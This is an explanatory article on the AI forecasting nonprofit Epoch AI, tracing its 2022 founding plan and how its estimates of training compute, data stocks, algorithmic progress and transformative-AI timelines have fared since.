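# Announcing Epoch (2022): the founding plan of an AI forecasting organization and what came of it

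## What did the 2022 announcement propose, and why?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organization that gathers data on how companies and universities build AI systems, looks for trends in the data and uses them to forecast where the technology is going. Seven people founded it in 2022 as Epoch and introduced it on 27 June on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the group measure trends in machine learning (the kind of AI in which a system learns from data) and build quantitative forecasts of "transformative AI". The post is a few hundred words long and mostly describes the plan, with very little argument that it would work.

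### Terms

The founders defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI systems with the potential for an effect on society "as large as that of the industrial revolution". Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that became Epoch's largest funder and has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025, already used the idea. Its *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) described AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Defining TAI by its effects makes it hard to forecast, because forecasters can't chart an effect on society years in advance. They need a measurable stand-in, and the one Epoch's founders knew best was computation.

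Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, a podcast interview with Filan, Epoch's director estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra took around 5×10^25 FLOP, and added that the guess could be off by a factor of five.

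Researchers measure numbers like these in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. They describe growth either in orders of magnitude per year or by doubling time, which is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. For example, compute that quadruples every year grows by log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6, orders of magnitude per year and has a doubling time of six months.

Algorithmic progress means better methods that let a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Sevilla's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. He says the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated its original training cost at around $100,000, and in 2024 trained an equivalent for about $700. That is a drop by a factor of about 140. Cheaper hardware explains some of it, but at the 35% yearly improvement Sevilla cites, hardware accounts for only a factor of four or five over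 five years.

### From a spreadsheet to an organization

Jaime Sevilla began a PhD at the University of Aberdeen in 2020. His CV lists the subject as explainability in Bayesian networks, a type of probabilistic model, so the forecasting work was a sideline. He told Filan that Epoch came out of his "frustration" during those years. People around him thought AI would matter enormously but discussed its progress without numbers, and he could find hardly any systematic study of the trends apart from a 2018 OpenAI post on compute. He gave a similar account in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, a TIME profile by Henshall (2024): "if nobody's doing it, then I better get to it."

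This is a founder's recollection from two years later, and "nobody" is too strong. When the group published its compute study in February 2022, it cited several earlier attempts to measure the same trend, including a follow-up to the OpenAI post and a 2020 paper by Neil Thompson and others on deep learning's growing demand for computation. It also credited three other projects that were then collecting data on models. But no large dataset existed, and the OpenAI post had relied on 15 systems.

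Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos began the project by recording parameter counts, the number of adjustable values that a model learns in training. Sevilla wrote in *Parameter count of ML systems through time* that this was "hardly the most important metric" but was easy to estimate. By then the two had over 100 entries and wanted volunteers who could give an hour a week. Volunteers only had to be able to work out the parameter count of a convolutional network (a common design for image recognition) from its architecture. A system was included if it had more than 1,000 citations, improved on the previous best result by more than 10%, or was historically important, which they judged informally.

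On 1 July 2021, *Parameter counts in Machine Learning* (Sevilla, 2021) announced the public release of the data, which by then covered 139 systems, and again invited people to join. Sevilla made these calls for volunteers in 2021, before he paused his PhD, which his CV dates to 2022. Henshall's profile puts the two events in the opposite order.

The volunteers then moved on to training compute, which is harder to determine. Developers often leave the figure out of their papers, so others have to estimate it from the type of chip, the number of chips and the length of the training run. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, compiled data on 123 systems and found that training compute had doubled roughly every six months since about 2010. All six researchers on the paper, then spread over six institutions in Britain, Germany, Spain and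 the United States, became founders of Epoch. The seventh founder was Eduardo Infante-Roldán, a software engineer.

The paper did well online, and Sevilla sought philanthropic funding. At a retreat in April 2022, the group decided to become an organization and chose the name Epoch using a Twitter poll. They announced it publicly two months later.

### The plan

In the forum text, Epoch's mission was to "clarify when and how TAI capabilities will be developed". The founders called these core questions for the "AI strategy" decisions of grantmakers, policy-makers and technical researchers. They did not explain how an answer would change anybody's decision, but Sevilla did in the Filan interview. He argued that whether a policy or a safety plan is feasible depends heavily on when a period of very fast automation begins and how long it lasts. For example, a plan that needs ten years of preparation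 is useless if the period starts in two.

"When" is clear, but "how" could mean the technical route to TAI, who builds it, or the speed of the transition. It probably means speed, because later in the same text the founders set out to predict "when and how fast" AI will be developed. The version on Epoch's own site also has a footnote to the mission statement, which links to an argument by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that takeoff speeds matter a great deal for alignment research. Takeoff speed is the pace at which AI goes from modestly useful to transformative. It is a separate forecast from the arrival date, since two people who both expect TAI in 2040 can still disagree about whether the world will have ten years of visible warning or one.

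The research agenda had two strands. The first was to collect data on trends in machine learning over the past two decades, explain them and extrapolate them. The second was to build forecasting models with techniques from economics and statistics. Epoch planned to use the measured trends to set the models' parameters, and to use the models to decide which trends were most worth measuring.

An invented example shows how that exchange works. Suppose a model assumes that training TAI with today's methods takes 10^30 FLOP, and that the largest training run so far used 10^24. The gap is six orders of magnitude. If training compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, the gap closes in ten years, and if it grows by 0.3, in twenty. The model is therefore of little use without a good measurement of growth, which is the trend researchers' job. Now suppose algorithmic progress also cuts the compute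 required to a third of its previous level each year, or by about 0.5 orders of magnitude. At the faster rate of compute growth, the gap then closes in between five and six years. Algorithmic progress matters nearly as much as compute growth in this model, so the trend researchers know to measure it next. One weakness is that trend data can't confirm the 10^30 figure, which has to come from a theory about what TAI requires.

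At launch, Epoch had done much more work on trends than on forecasting. For trends, it had a published paper, a dataset and several shorter pieces, including a projection of future compute and a guide to estimating the compute used to train a model. For forecasting, it had two articles by Anson Ho explaining models from Open Philanthropy. One was the "biological anchors" model, which estimates the compute needed for TAI partly by comparison with the human brain, and the other was called "semi-informative priors". Epoch planned to build its own forecasting models but had not yet done so.

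The founders also wrote that progress on their questions would require moving "towards a field of AI forecasting", and they committed to building tools, gathering data and creating "a scientific ecosystem". As evidence, they pointed to the compute dataset and an interactive tool for exploring it, which they had already made public. Our World in Data, The Economist and the OECD had featured the work. The founders were committing to share data, but they did not promise to publish everything, and in the comments two days later Sevilla described circumstances in which Epoch would withhold work.

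Finally, the announcement said Epoch would "opportunistically" study questions in AI governance where it was well placed to help, such as near-term advances in AI or compute governance, which means using computing power to regulate AI. Lennart Heim, one of the founders, already specialized in compute governance. Sevilla explained to Filan that compute suits regulators because they can count it and can deny people access to it. President Biden's executive order on AI later relied on compute being countable when it placed extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

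### People and money

The seven founders were Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Heim, Villalobos, Infante-Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Ho. Their two advisers were Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, who had developed the semi-informative priors model that Ho had just explained, and Neil Thompson of MIT, whose 2020 paper the group had cited.

Epoch was not a separate legal entity at first. Rethink Priorities, a research charity from the effective altruism movement, legally housed the project as its fiscal sponsor. Rethink Priorities (2022) offered this service, by invitation only, to let strong teams focus on their work and leave daily operations to someone else. In a summary of its first impact report, Epoch called Rethink's Special Projects team a core part of its success.

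The founders planned to hire two to four full-time staff that summer, at salaries from $60,000 for entry-level roles to $80,000 for senior ones. Open Philanthropy awarded Epoch $1,960,000 in June 2022, according to its grant page, *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. Even a full-time team of eleven, all on the senior salary, would have cost $880,000 a year before overheads, so the grant gave Epoch about two years of security. The announcement mentions Open Philanthropy as a close collaborator and as Davidson's employer, but not as Epoch's funder. Open Philanthropy had also been funding Sevilla before Epoch existed, as he and his colleagues disclosed in the acknowledgments of the compute paper.

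### Edits and later readings

Copies of the announcement differ in whom they list as Epoch's close collaborators. The copy on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, lists MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, first. The Effective Altruism Forum copy omits the laboratory. A footnote explains that Epoch worked with individual MIT researchers but was not allowed to use the institute's name to imply a partnership.

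The forum copies are a better guide to what the founders told readers in June 2022 than the page on Epoch's own site, which has changed more since then. That page now uses the organization's later name, Epoch AI, throughout, describes it as a "research initiative" in the summary, and has "when and how" where the forum copies have "when and how fast". The biographies have also been updated, and Heim's now lists his job at the RAND Corporation, which he took after the announcement. In an older copy of the page, Epoch put the biographies of later recruits such as Ben Cottier and Matthew Barnett directly beneath the sentence about seven founding members.

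Some ideas that people now associate with the founding plan are missing from every version of it. One is the division of AI progress into compute, data and algorithms, which comes from the opening sentence of the February paper. In that paper, Sevilla and colleagues chose compute because it was the easiest of the three to quantify, and left data for future work. The announcement refers only to "trends". Another is Sevilla's comparison of Epoch with William Nordhaus, the economist who built early models of climate change, which comes from the 2024 TIME profile.

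Neutrality is the more important case. The 2022 announcement does not use the words "neutral", "independent" or "impartial", and its second summary point advertises close collaboration with Rethink Priorities and Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the organization's current description of itself, says it was founded to help people understand AI "from a neutral perspective". In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla wrote that the organization is "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will benefit society. The founders may well have had this neutrality in mind in 2022.

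But the founders did not present Epoch as a safety organization either. Outside the site's footnote, the announcement contains no claim that AI is dangerous and no position on whether its development should speed up or slow down. Open Philanthropy, the funder, made the link to AI risk explicit by filing the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

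## How did Epoch measure compute, data and algorithms, and have its findings held?

Epoch's researchers had already measured compute, and in the two years after the launch they also forecast when training text would run out and estimated how fast algorithms improve. The overall compute trend has held up well, but the slower trend they saw among the largest models has not. They later pushed back the date when they expected text to run out, and other researchers now dispute what the algorithm estimates mean.

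### Two ways to estimate training compute

When developers don't publish a model's training compute, Epoch's researchers usually estimate it with one of two methods. Both appear in OpenAI's 2018 post on compute, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*.

The first method is to count operations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. During training the computer must also work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

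6 × (1.75×10^11) × (3×10^11) ≈ 3.2×10^23 FLOP

The second method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed that they reach in practice. Chips fall well short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Take an invented cluster of 1,000 chips that runs for 30 days (2.6 million seconds), with a peak of 3.12×10^14 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilization:

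1,000 × (2.6×10^6) × (3.12×10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.2×10^23 FLOP

The answer matches GPT-3's, but it depends heavily on the assumed 40% utilization. At 10%, the same cluster would have done 8×10^22 FLOP, a quarter as much. Sevilla and colleagues wrote in a footnote to their summary of the 2022 compute paper that they had often assumed 10%. OpenAI had usually assumed 33%. Epoch's own guide from the same year, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, recommends 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks.

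When Sevilla and colleagues calculated their ranges, they allowed for errors by multiplying each estimate by a random number between a half and two. That doesn't cover a fourfold error, but the effect on the trend is probably small. Underestimating every system by the same factor wouldn't change the growth rate, so the assumption distorts the doubling time only if they used it more at one end of the period than at the other.

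Researchers can also use each method to check the other. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom, OpenAI got 5.0×10^17 FLOP from the hardware and 4.7×10^17 from counting operations. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's current account of its methods, says that Epoch's researchers now prefer counting where both methods are possible, because it doesn't require a guess about utilization.

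### The three eras

Sevilla and colleagues applied these methods to their 123 "milestone" systems, which dated from 1952 to 2022. Every system had to involve learning, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. They added use in a notable setting to the parameter dataset's tests of notability, such as citations and historical importance. Papers from 2020 onward had little time to gather citations, so the researchers relied on their own judgment for those.

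They divided the history into three eras:

| Trend | Systems | Doubling time | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17–29 months |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4–9 months |
| Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 8–17 months |

The second and third rows overlap in time. On this account, a few companies began in late 2015 to train models with far more compute than the existing trend implied, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, while other developers stayed on that trend.

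OpenAI had found much faster growth. From 15 systems, it estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018 rather than six, or growth of roughly ten times a year rather than four. Sevilla and colleagues nearly reproduced that result, getting 3.7 months, when they restricted their own data to about the same years. OpenAI's period happened to end with the huge AlphaGo systems, and people who extrapolated from it expected far too much growth.

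Sevilla and colleagues thought that either a single trend had slowed after 2017, or a separate group of large models had split from the rest and OpenAI had mixed the two groups. They favored the second explanation, which is the basis for their third era.

In their summary, the researchers called the three-era framing "one of the more speculative contributions" of the paper. OpenAI had already separated the years before and after 2012, so the new and speculative part was the large-scale era. The researchers chose its few models by looking at the graph, then set a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. Looser thresholds gave similar doubling times of between 10 and 12 months, which is somewhat reassuring but can't show that the large models were really a separate population. They also warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

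The ten-month doubling time didn't last. In its *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (range 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. Doubling every ten months would mean growth of only 2.3× a year. Compute among the top five models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, but at the slower rate it would have grown a little over 100-fold.

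The comparison isn't quite fair, because the large-scale group of 2022 mixed language models with game-playing systems, while the current figure covers only language models. An appendix to the 2022 paper gave a separate estimate for language models of 4.8 months, based on 36 systems. That estimate matched the next four years better than the large-scale trend did.

### What secrecy does to the numbers

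Both estimation methods require details that companies now tend to withhold. Sevilla told Filan in 2024 that the leading laboratories had become more reluctant to share them, so Epoch had to work from leaks, rumors and a third method based on test scores. The researchers fit a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute they know, and then use the curves to estimate another model's compute from its scores. They estimated the compute of Google's Gemini Ultra this way and also from guesses about Google's chips and training time, and the two results were similar.

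Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be. A "Confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31, each with 90% probability. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is graded "Speculative".

The growth rate is fairly robust to an error of that size because compute has grown so much. If Epoch had overestimated the compute of all the newest models by a factor of 31 and got the 2020 models right, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to about 320-fold, which is still 2.7× a year. A more plausible fivefold error would leave about 3.8× a year. Errors due to secrecy are therefore unlikely to be large enough to bring growth down to the ten-month doubling time, but they do mean that the difference between 4× and 5× deserves little weight.

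Secrecy causes two further problems. First, Epoch dates a model by its public release, but Sevilla guessed that companies were internally testing models that might be two to four times larger than the public ones. Second, compute estimates based on test scores can't be used to study whether more compute leads to better scores, because they are based on the assumption that it does, so Epoch tells users to leave them out of such analyses. In an opinion piece announced in *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch's researchers asked developers to publish their compute figures routinely, but frontier companies have mostly become more secretive about them.

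### When does the text run out?

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the stock of human-written text with the amount that developers use. Use is growing faster than the stock, and they forecast when it would catch up. In the first version, they expected developers to exhaust the supply of high-quality text before 2026. In the June 2024 revision, which covers public human text in general, they estimated that use would match the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

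To estimate the stock of text on the web, Epoch started with the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. These figures give around 440 trillion tokens. Epoch's full simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, had a median of 510 trillion and a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Because much web text is junk, they then reduced the total to the 10% to 40% that they judged developers could use without harming performance. They also counted training on the same text more than once as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. These adjustments roughly cancel out and leave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

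The paper found that the amount of data used in training had grown by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.4×. The largest training datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. At that pace, growing to 400 trillion, an increase of 1.6 orders of magnitude, would take a little over four years, until 2028. The paper's actual projection is a mixture of this trend and a projection of how much data the available compute would call for.

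The date moved mainly because ideas about what counted as high-quality text changed. Work published in 2023 showed that carefully filtered web pages could train a better model than curated collections of books and papers, which made the usable stock much larger. Another 2023 study measured how much developers could gain by repeating data. Epoch also softened its conclusion. It still argued that human text could not sustain growth past the end of the decade, but thought developers would probably get around the limit with AI-generated text, other kinds of data or more efficient training.

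In 2026 it is too early to judge the revised forecast. Its window has only just opened, and the developers of many leading models don't disclose how much text they use. Training compute provides an indirect check. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock of text to run out when a training run reached about 5×10^28 FLOP, and the largest run in Epoch AI's overview of its data used about a hundredth of that. By the paper's formula, a run of this smaller size would use about 40 trillion tokens, a tenth of the effective stock. Developers who train smaller models on more text, to make them cheaper to run, would exhaust the stock sooner. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that moderate use of this approach would bring the date forward by a year.

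### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers can count compute and data, but they have to infer algorithmic progress. One way is to pick a level of performance and measure how much less compute newer models need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this in 2020 with AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, and found that the compute required had halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that the estimate can vary by about a factor of ten depending on the level chosen. Progress looks slow if the level is low, because old methods can reach it with a bit more compute, and almost unlimited if the level is very high, because old methods might never reach it.

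They instead fitted an equation to published image classifiers, predicting accuracy from training compute, the amount of data and the year of publication. In their fit, one year of progress was worth 0.159 units of improvement, and an increase of one in the natural logarithm of compute was worth 0.154. A year was therefore equivalent to raising that logarithm by about 1.03, or multiplying compute by 2.8, so the compute needed for a given result halves in about eight months. Their own final estimate of this halving time was nine months, with a 95% range from 4 to 25.

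Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the same idea on about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error to its size and its training data:

error = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to be estimated. The researchers then let each parameter and token count for more in later years, and estimated how quickly their value had to rise to fit the data. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months.

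Ho and colleagues' estimate, extended over 2014 to 2023, implies that better algorithms had the same effect as using 22,000 times as much compute. They were cautious about that number because they had not observed a gain even half as large anywhere in their data, and they noted that some innovations might only help in large models. Developers had also introduced better methods and bigger training runs at the same time, which made their effects hard to separate.

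In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the factor of 22,000 by experiment. Neil Thompson, one of Epoch's original advisers, co-wrote both papers. The team trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much compute each one saved. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10. When the team added figures from other papers for innovations it had not tested, the total was still below 100.

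Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. The team compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the leading design before it. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The team extrapolated this pattern to the size of 2023 models and added a smaller gain from better rules for balancing model size against data. This brought the total gain to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the switch to the transformer and the better balancing rules.

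The yearly rates differ less than the totals do. Growth of 2.1× a year corresponds to a halving time of about 11 months, which is within Ho and colleagues' range. The totals are also hard to compare because Gundlach and colleagues date the 22,000× to 2012–2023, two years longer than the period in the original text. Their own figure is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3 has. They say it is sensitive to how well they measured the LSTM's scaling.

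More damagingly, Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the gain from an innovation grows with compute, algorithmic progress that looks steady over time may largely reflect developers buying more chips. They also show that the measured rate depends on the starting point. The same sequence of ever larger models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, and not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer of the same scale.

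This is a problem for the kind of forecast Epoch planned, which adds compute growth and algorithmic progress as though they were independent. Replacing a threefold yearly gain with 2.1× in such a model would delay the result only modestly. But if algorithmic gains depend on scale, a slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

### From papers to chips

The 2022 dataset has since grown to more than 3,200 models, and Epoch AI now also keeps databases of chips, computing clusters and data centers, partly because companies can leave a model's compute out of their papers. A data center that uses as much power as a city is harder to hide, and Epoch's researchers track data centers through satellite images and permits.

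In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimated how much compute each of five leading developers uses. It combined the companies' statements about electrical power with financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own data center work, and expressed the results in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. It estimated that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of about 1.3 to 2.2 million. Google DeepMind's range was 1.0 to 2.5 million, so either company could have been ahead.

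In autumn 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. They also reported that the capacity added each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6× in 2023.

That second figure is hard to reconcile with training runs growing 5× a year over the long term. If both rates continued, the largest runs' share of new capacity would double each year. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so companies could keep up the faster pace for a while by moving compute from experiments to final runs. Eventually, though, either chip production has to grow faster or training runs have to grow more slowly.

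## What became of the plan to forecast transformative AI?

Epoch's researchers built or adapted several forecasting models, but they did not present any of the main ones as their best guess of when TAI would arrive. Over time they moved towards measuring current AI and projecting a few years ahead. Their first attempt at forecasting TAI, made before Epoch had a name, was based on someone else's model.

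### Biological anchors and the first projection

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published the biological anchors model in 2020. It compares the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI) with the compute available to developers over time. Cotra based her guesses about the compute needed on biology, such as the computation performed by a human brain, or by all animal brains over evolutionary history. The model measures available compute as "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as though they were extra chips. TAI becomes feasible when effective compute reaches the requirement. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives 2053 as Cotra's median date.

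In March 2022, three months before the announcement, some of Epoch's founders published a projection, now on Epoch AI's site, that kept Cotra's anchors but replaced her compute forecast. They extrapolated the measured growth of training compute, whereas Cotra had forecast chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress separately. Their projection left out algorithmic progress.

They did not expect compute to keep doubling every six months, because spending on AI can't outgrow the economy forever. They assumed that growth would eventually fall back to about the pace of Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, with a doubling time of around 20 months. They considered three scenarios for when this would happen, depending on how fast computing gets cheaper:

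| Time for computing costs to fall tenfold | Fast growth continues for | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 years | about 8 years | 0.75 |
| 7 years | about 12 years | 0.20 |
| 4 years | about 18 years | 0.05 |

The change is gradual. The projection blends the two growth rates, using a weight w that starts at 1 and shrinks:

growth rate = (fast rate)^w × (slow rate)^(1−w)

w = e^(−t²/2R²)

Here t is the number of years since 2022 and R is the number of years from 2022 to the "reversion date". The founders wrote that w is one half at the reversion date, but their formula gives 0.61, so the slowdown is a little gentler than they described.

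In their simulations, the largest training run passes the median anchor, about 10^34.4 FLOP, around August 2046, with a 95% range from June 2039 to July 2060. It passes the lowest anchor in 2030 and the highest in 2072. The founders called these results "projections, not predictions". They wanted to know what 70 years of trends would imply if "naively extrapolated", and they warned that Moore's law might well break down.

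### How the projection has done

The founders projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 8×10^25 FLOP, with a range from 2.1×10^25 to 1.4×10^26. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP to train, roughly 6 times the central projection and 3.6 times the top of the range.

The assumed slowdown explains little of this gap. If the reversion date is 2030, w is still 0.93 after three years, and the growth rate to 2025 is only about 8% lower than it would be with no slowdown. This reduces the projected run by a factor of about 1.4. Timing matters more. The formula places 2025 exactly three years after the start, but Grok 4 came out half a year later, which accounts for a factor of 2. Frontier compute has also grown about 5× a year, not the roughly 4× the founders assumed, which adds a factor of about 2.2 over three and a half years.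 Multiplied together, these three factors roughly account for the gap.

None of these errors is large, and the founders had said they weren't making a prediction, but their range was too narrow. Grok 4's training compute is nearly twice the upper bound, even after allowing for the extra half year. The simulations covered uncertainty about growth rates and the reversion date, but not the chance that one company would exceed the trend.

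Someone has probably trained a larger model since. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026, but the leading developers rarely publish their figures. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, found no reliable estimates for recent models, but it quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. That would be roughly on Epoch's long-term trend.

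In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Still, if a company can reach the frontier with a fifth of Grok 4's compute or less, the size of the largest run is a weaker guide to capabilities than in 2022. A forecast then depends more on algorithmic progress, which the founders had left out.

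Cotra's forecast went wrong in the same place. Alexander, citing a review by John Crox, reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, while Epoch's data implied 10.7×. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved about 3× a year on Epoch's numbers and 1.3× on Cotra's. The gap between GPT-3's training compute in 2020 and the median anchor is about 11 orders of magnitude. Closing it would take nearly twenty years at a constant 3.6× a year, and between ten and eleven years at 10.7×.

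Crox also put Epoch's numbers into a later model by Tom Davidson, one of Epoch's original advisers. The model's original median was 2043, and the new result was 2030. The founders had planned this kind of exchange between trend research and forecasting models, although an outsider carried it out. The result has the weaknesses of both, since Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 2.1× a year for algorithms would cut the growth of effective compute to about 7.5×, and trend data cannot show whether the anchors are in the right place.

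### From arrival dates to scenarios

Epoch's researchers tried to replace the anchors in 2023 with a framework called the Direct Approach. As developers add parameters and data, a language model's error falls towards a minimum above zero, because human text is partly unpredictable. The closer the error gets to this minimum, the more text a judge has to read to tell the model's writing from a human's. If the judge can't tell the difference over the length of a scientific paper, the model can presumably write the paper, and cheap automated science would probably be transformative.

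The researchers used a scaling law to calculate how much compute this would take, then compared the answer with projections of spending, chip performance and algorithmic progress. The final version of the model, on Epoch AI's site, has a median arrival date of 2029 for transformative AI. It gives a 57% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2030 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2084 or not at all.

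Several inputs came from polls of Epoch's staff. One was the length of text over which the model must pass as human, with an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (a typical paper has about 5,600). Another was the "slowdown factor", or how much more text a human judge needs than a statistically ideal judge to tell the model from a human. The staff's median was 53, and the middle 70% of their distribution ran from about 10 to 290.

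The researchers called the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective input, and the result is extremely sensitive to it. With their central constants for the scaling law, the error above the floor shrinks only as the 0.15th power of compute, so changing the slowdown factor tenfold changes the compute requirement by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. The researchers later moved their estimates towards 10^25 FLOP because the method gives an upper bound, but the same tenfold change still shifts the requirement by more than four orders of magnitude.

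The model's other inputs also affected its forecast. At its launch in May 2023, the median was 2036. That October, the researchers raised the assumed growth in spending from 34–91% a year to 146–246%, and also revised the assumptions about algorithmic progress. They wrote that the output was not their all-things-considered view. When Matthew Barnett introduced the framework in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), he had written that it would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting TAI. Nobody can check the 2029 date yet, but the median deserves little weight because it moved seven years within months of publication.

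Both of these models take investment as an extrapolated input, while Epoch's economic model, *GATE* (2025), calculates it. Investment buys effective compute, which lets AI automate a growing share of work tasks. This automation raises economic output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Users set how much compute would automate all work, how gradually automation proceeds before that point, and how well automated tasks substitute for the ones people still do. If the two kinds of task are strong complements, the remaining human tasks hold back growth.

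According to the organization's impact report for 2025, the main result is that AI could produce explosive growth, with more than a fifth of yearly output reinvested in AI, even when investors are unsure how much work AI can automate.

In GATE, a benevolent planner makes every investment decision to maximize people's consumption over time. The model has no competing companies, wages, prices or interest rates, which its creators acknowledged makes it harder to test against real data. It also leaves out limits on training data, which probably makes automation too fast, and AI's effect on research in other fields, which may make growth too slow. The compute needed to automate all work is a guess, as in Cotra's model. GATE shows how much investment could be worthwhile if its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that anyone will invest that much.

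*AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned and Epoch AI published in September 2025, is closer to an ordinary forecast. The researchers assumed that compute drives AI progress and that its growth would continue unless they found a clear obstacle. They examined power, chips, data and investment and judged that the problems with each could be overcome. According to Epoch AI's summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, frontier clusters in 2030 could support training runs of about 10^29 FLOP. That is only about twice the founders' old central projection for 2030, 10^28.67 FLOP.

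The researchers then extended the trends in benchmark scores to predict what AI would be able to do. This works only for tasks where AI is already improving, so it misses sudden breakthroughs. They wrote that their approach could not predict when AI would match a skilled human at any cognitive task, which is very close to the question Epoch had been founded to answer three years earlier.

Some of the forecasts already look too cautious. The researchers expected that by 2030 AI would help mathematicians formalize proof sketches, turning an outline into a proof that a computer can check. They said AI had shown little improvement with scale at autonomously proving "a new substantive mathematical theorem", but just over a year later, AI systems had proved substantial new theorems. The predictions for mathematics were very low, but the researchers had offered them as a minimum, so the new theorems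 don't refute them.

They also expected AI companies' revenue to keep tripling each year and to reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. In the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Elliot Stewart put annualized revenue (the current rate of sales, scaled to a full year) at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. The two companies' combined revenue would pass $200 billion if it doubled, and more than three years remain before 2030.

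### A measure of capability

The 2022 agenda had no general measure of what AI systems could do. Epoch could track inputs such as compute, but forecasting transformative AI also requires a way to tell whether those inputs are producing more capable systems. Individual benchmarks don't stay useful for long, because models soon get nearly everything right and their scores become too similar to tell them apart.

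The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), introduced in October 2025, combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks into one score per model. Each model needs at least four results. Few models have taken all the same tests, so the method relies on overlap. If models A and B have both taken an easy test, and B and C have both taken a hard one, B's results link the two tests, so researchers can place A and C on the same scale even though they share no test. Epoch's staff developed the approach with researchers at Google DeepMind, which commissioned the work.

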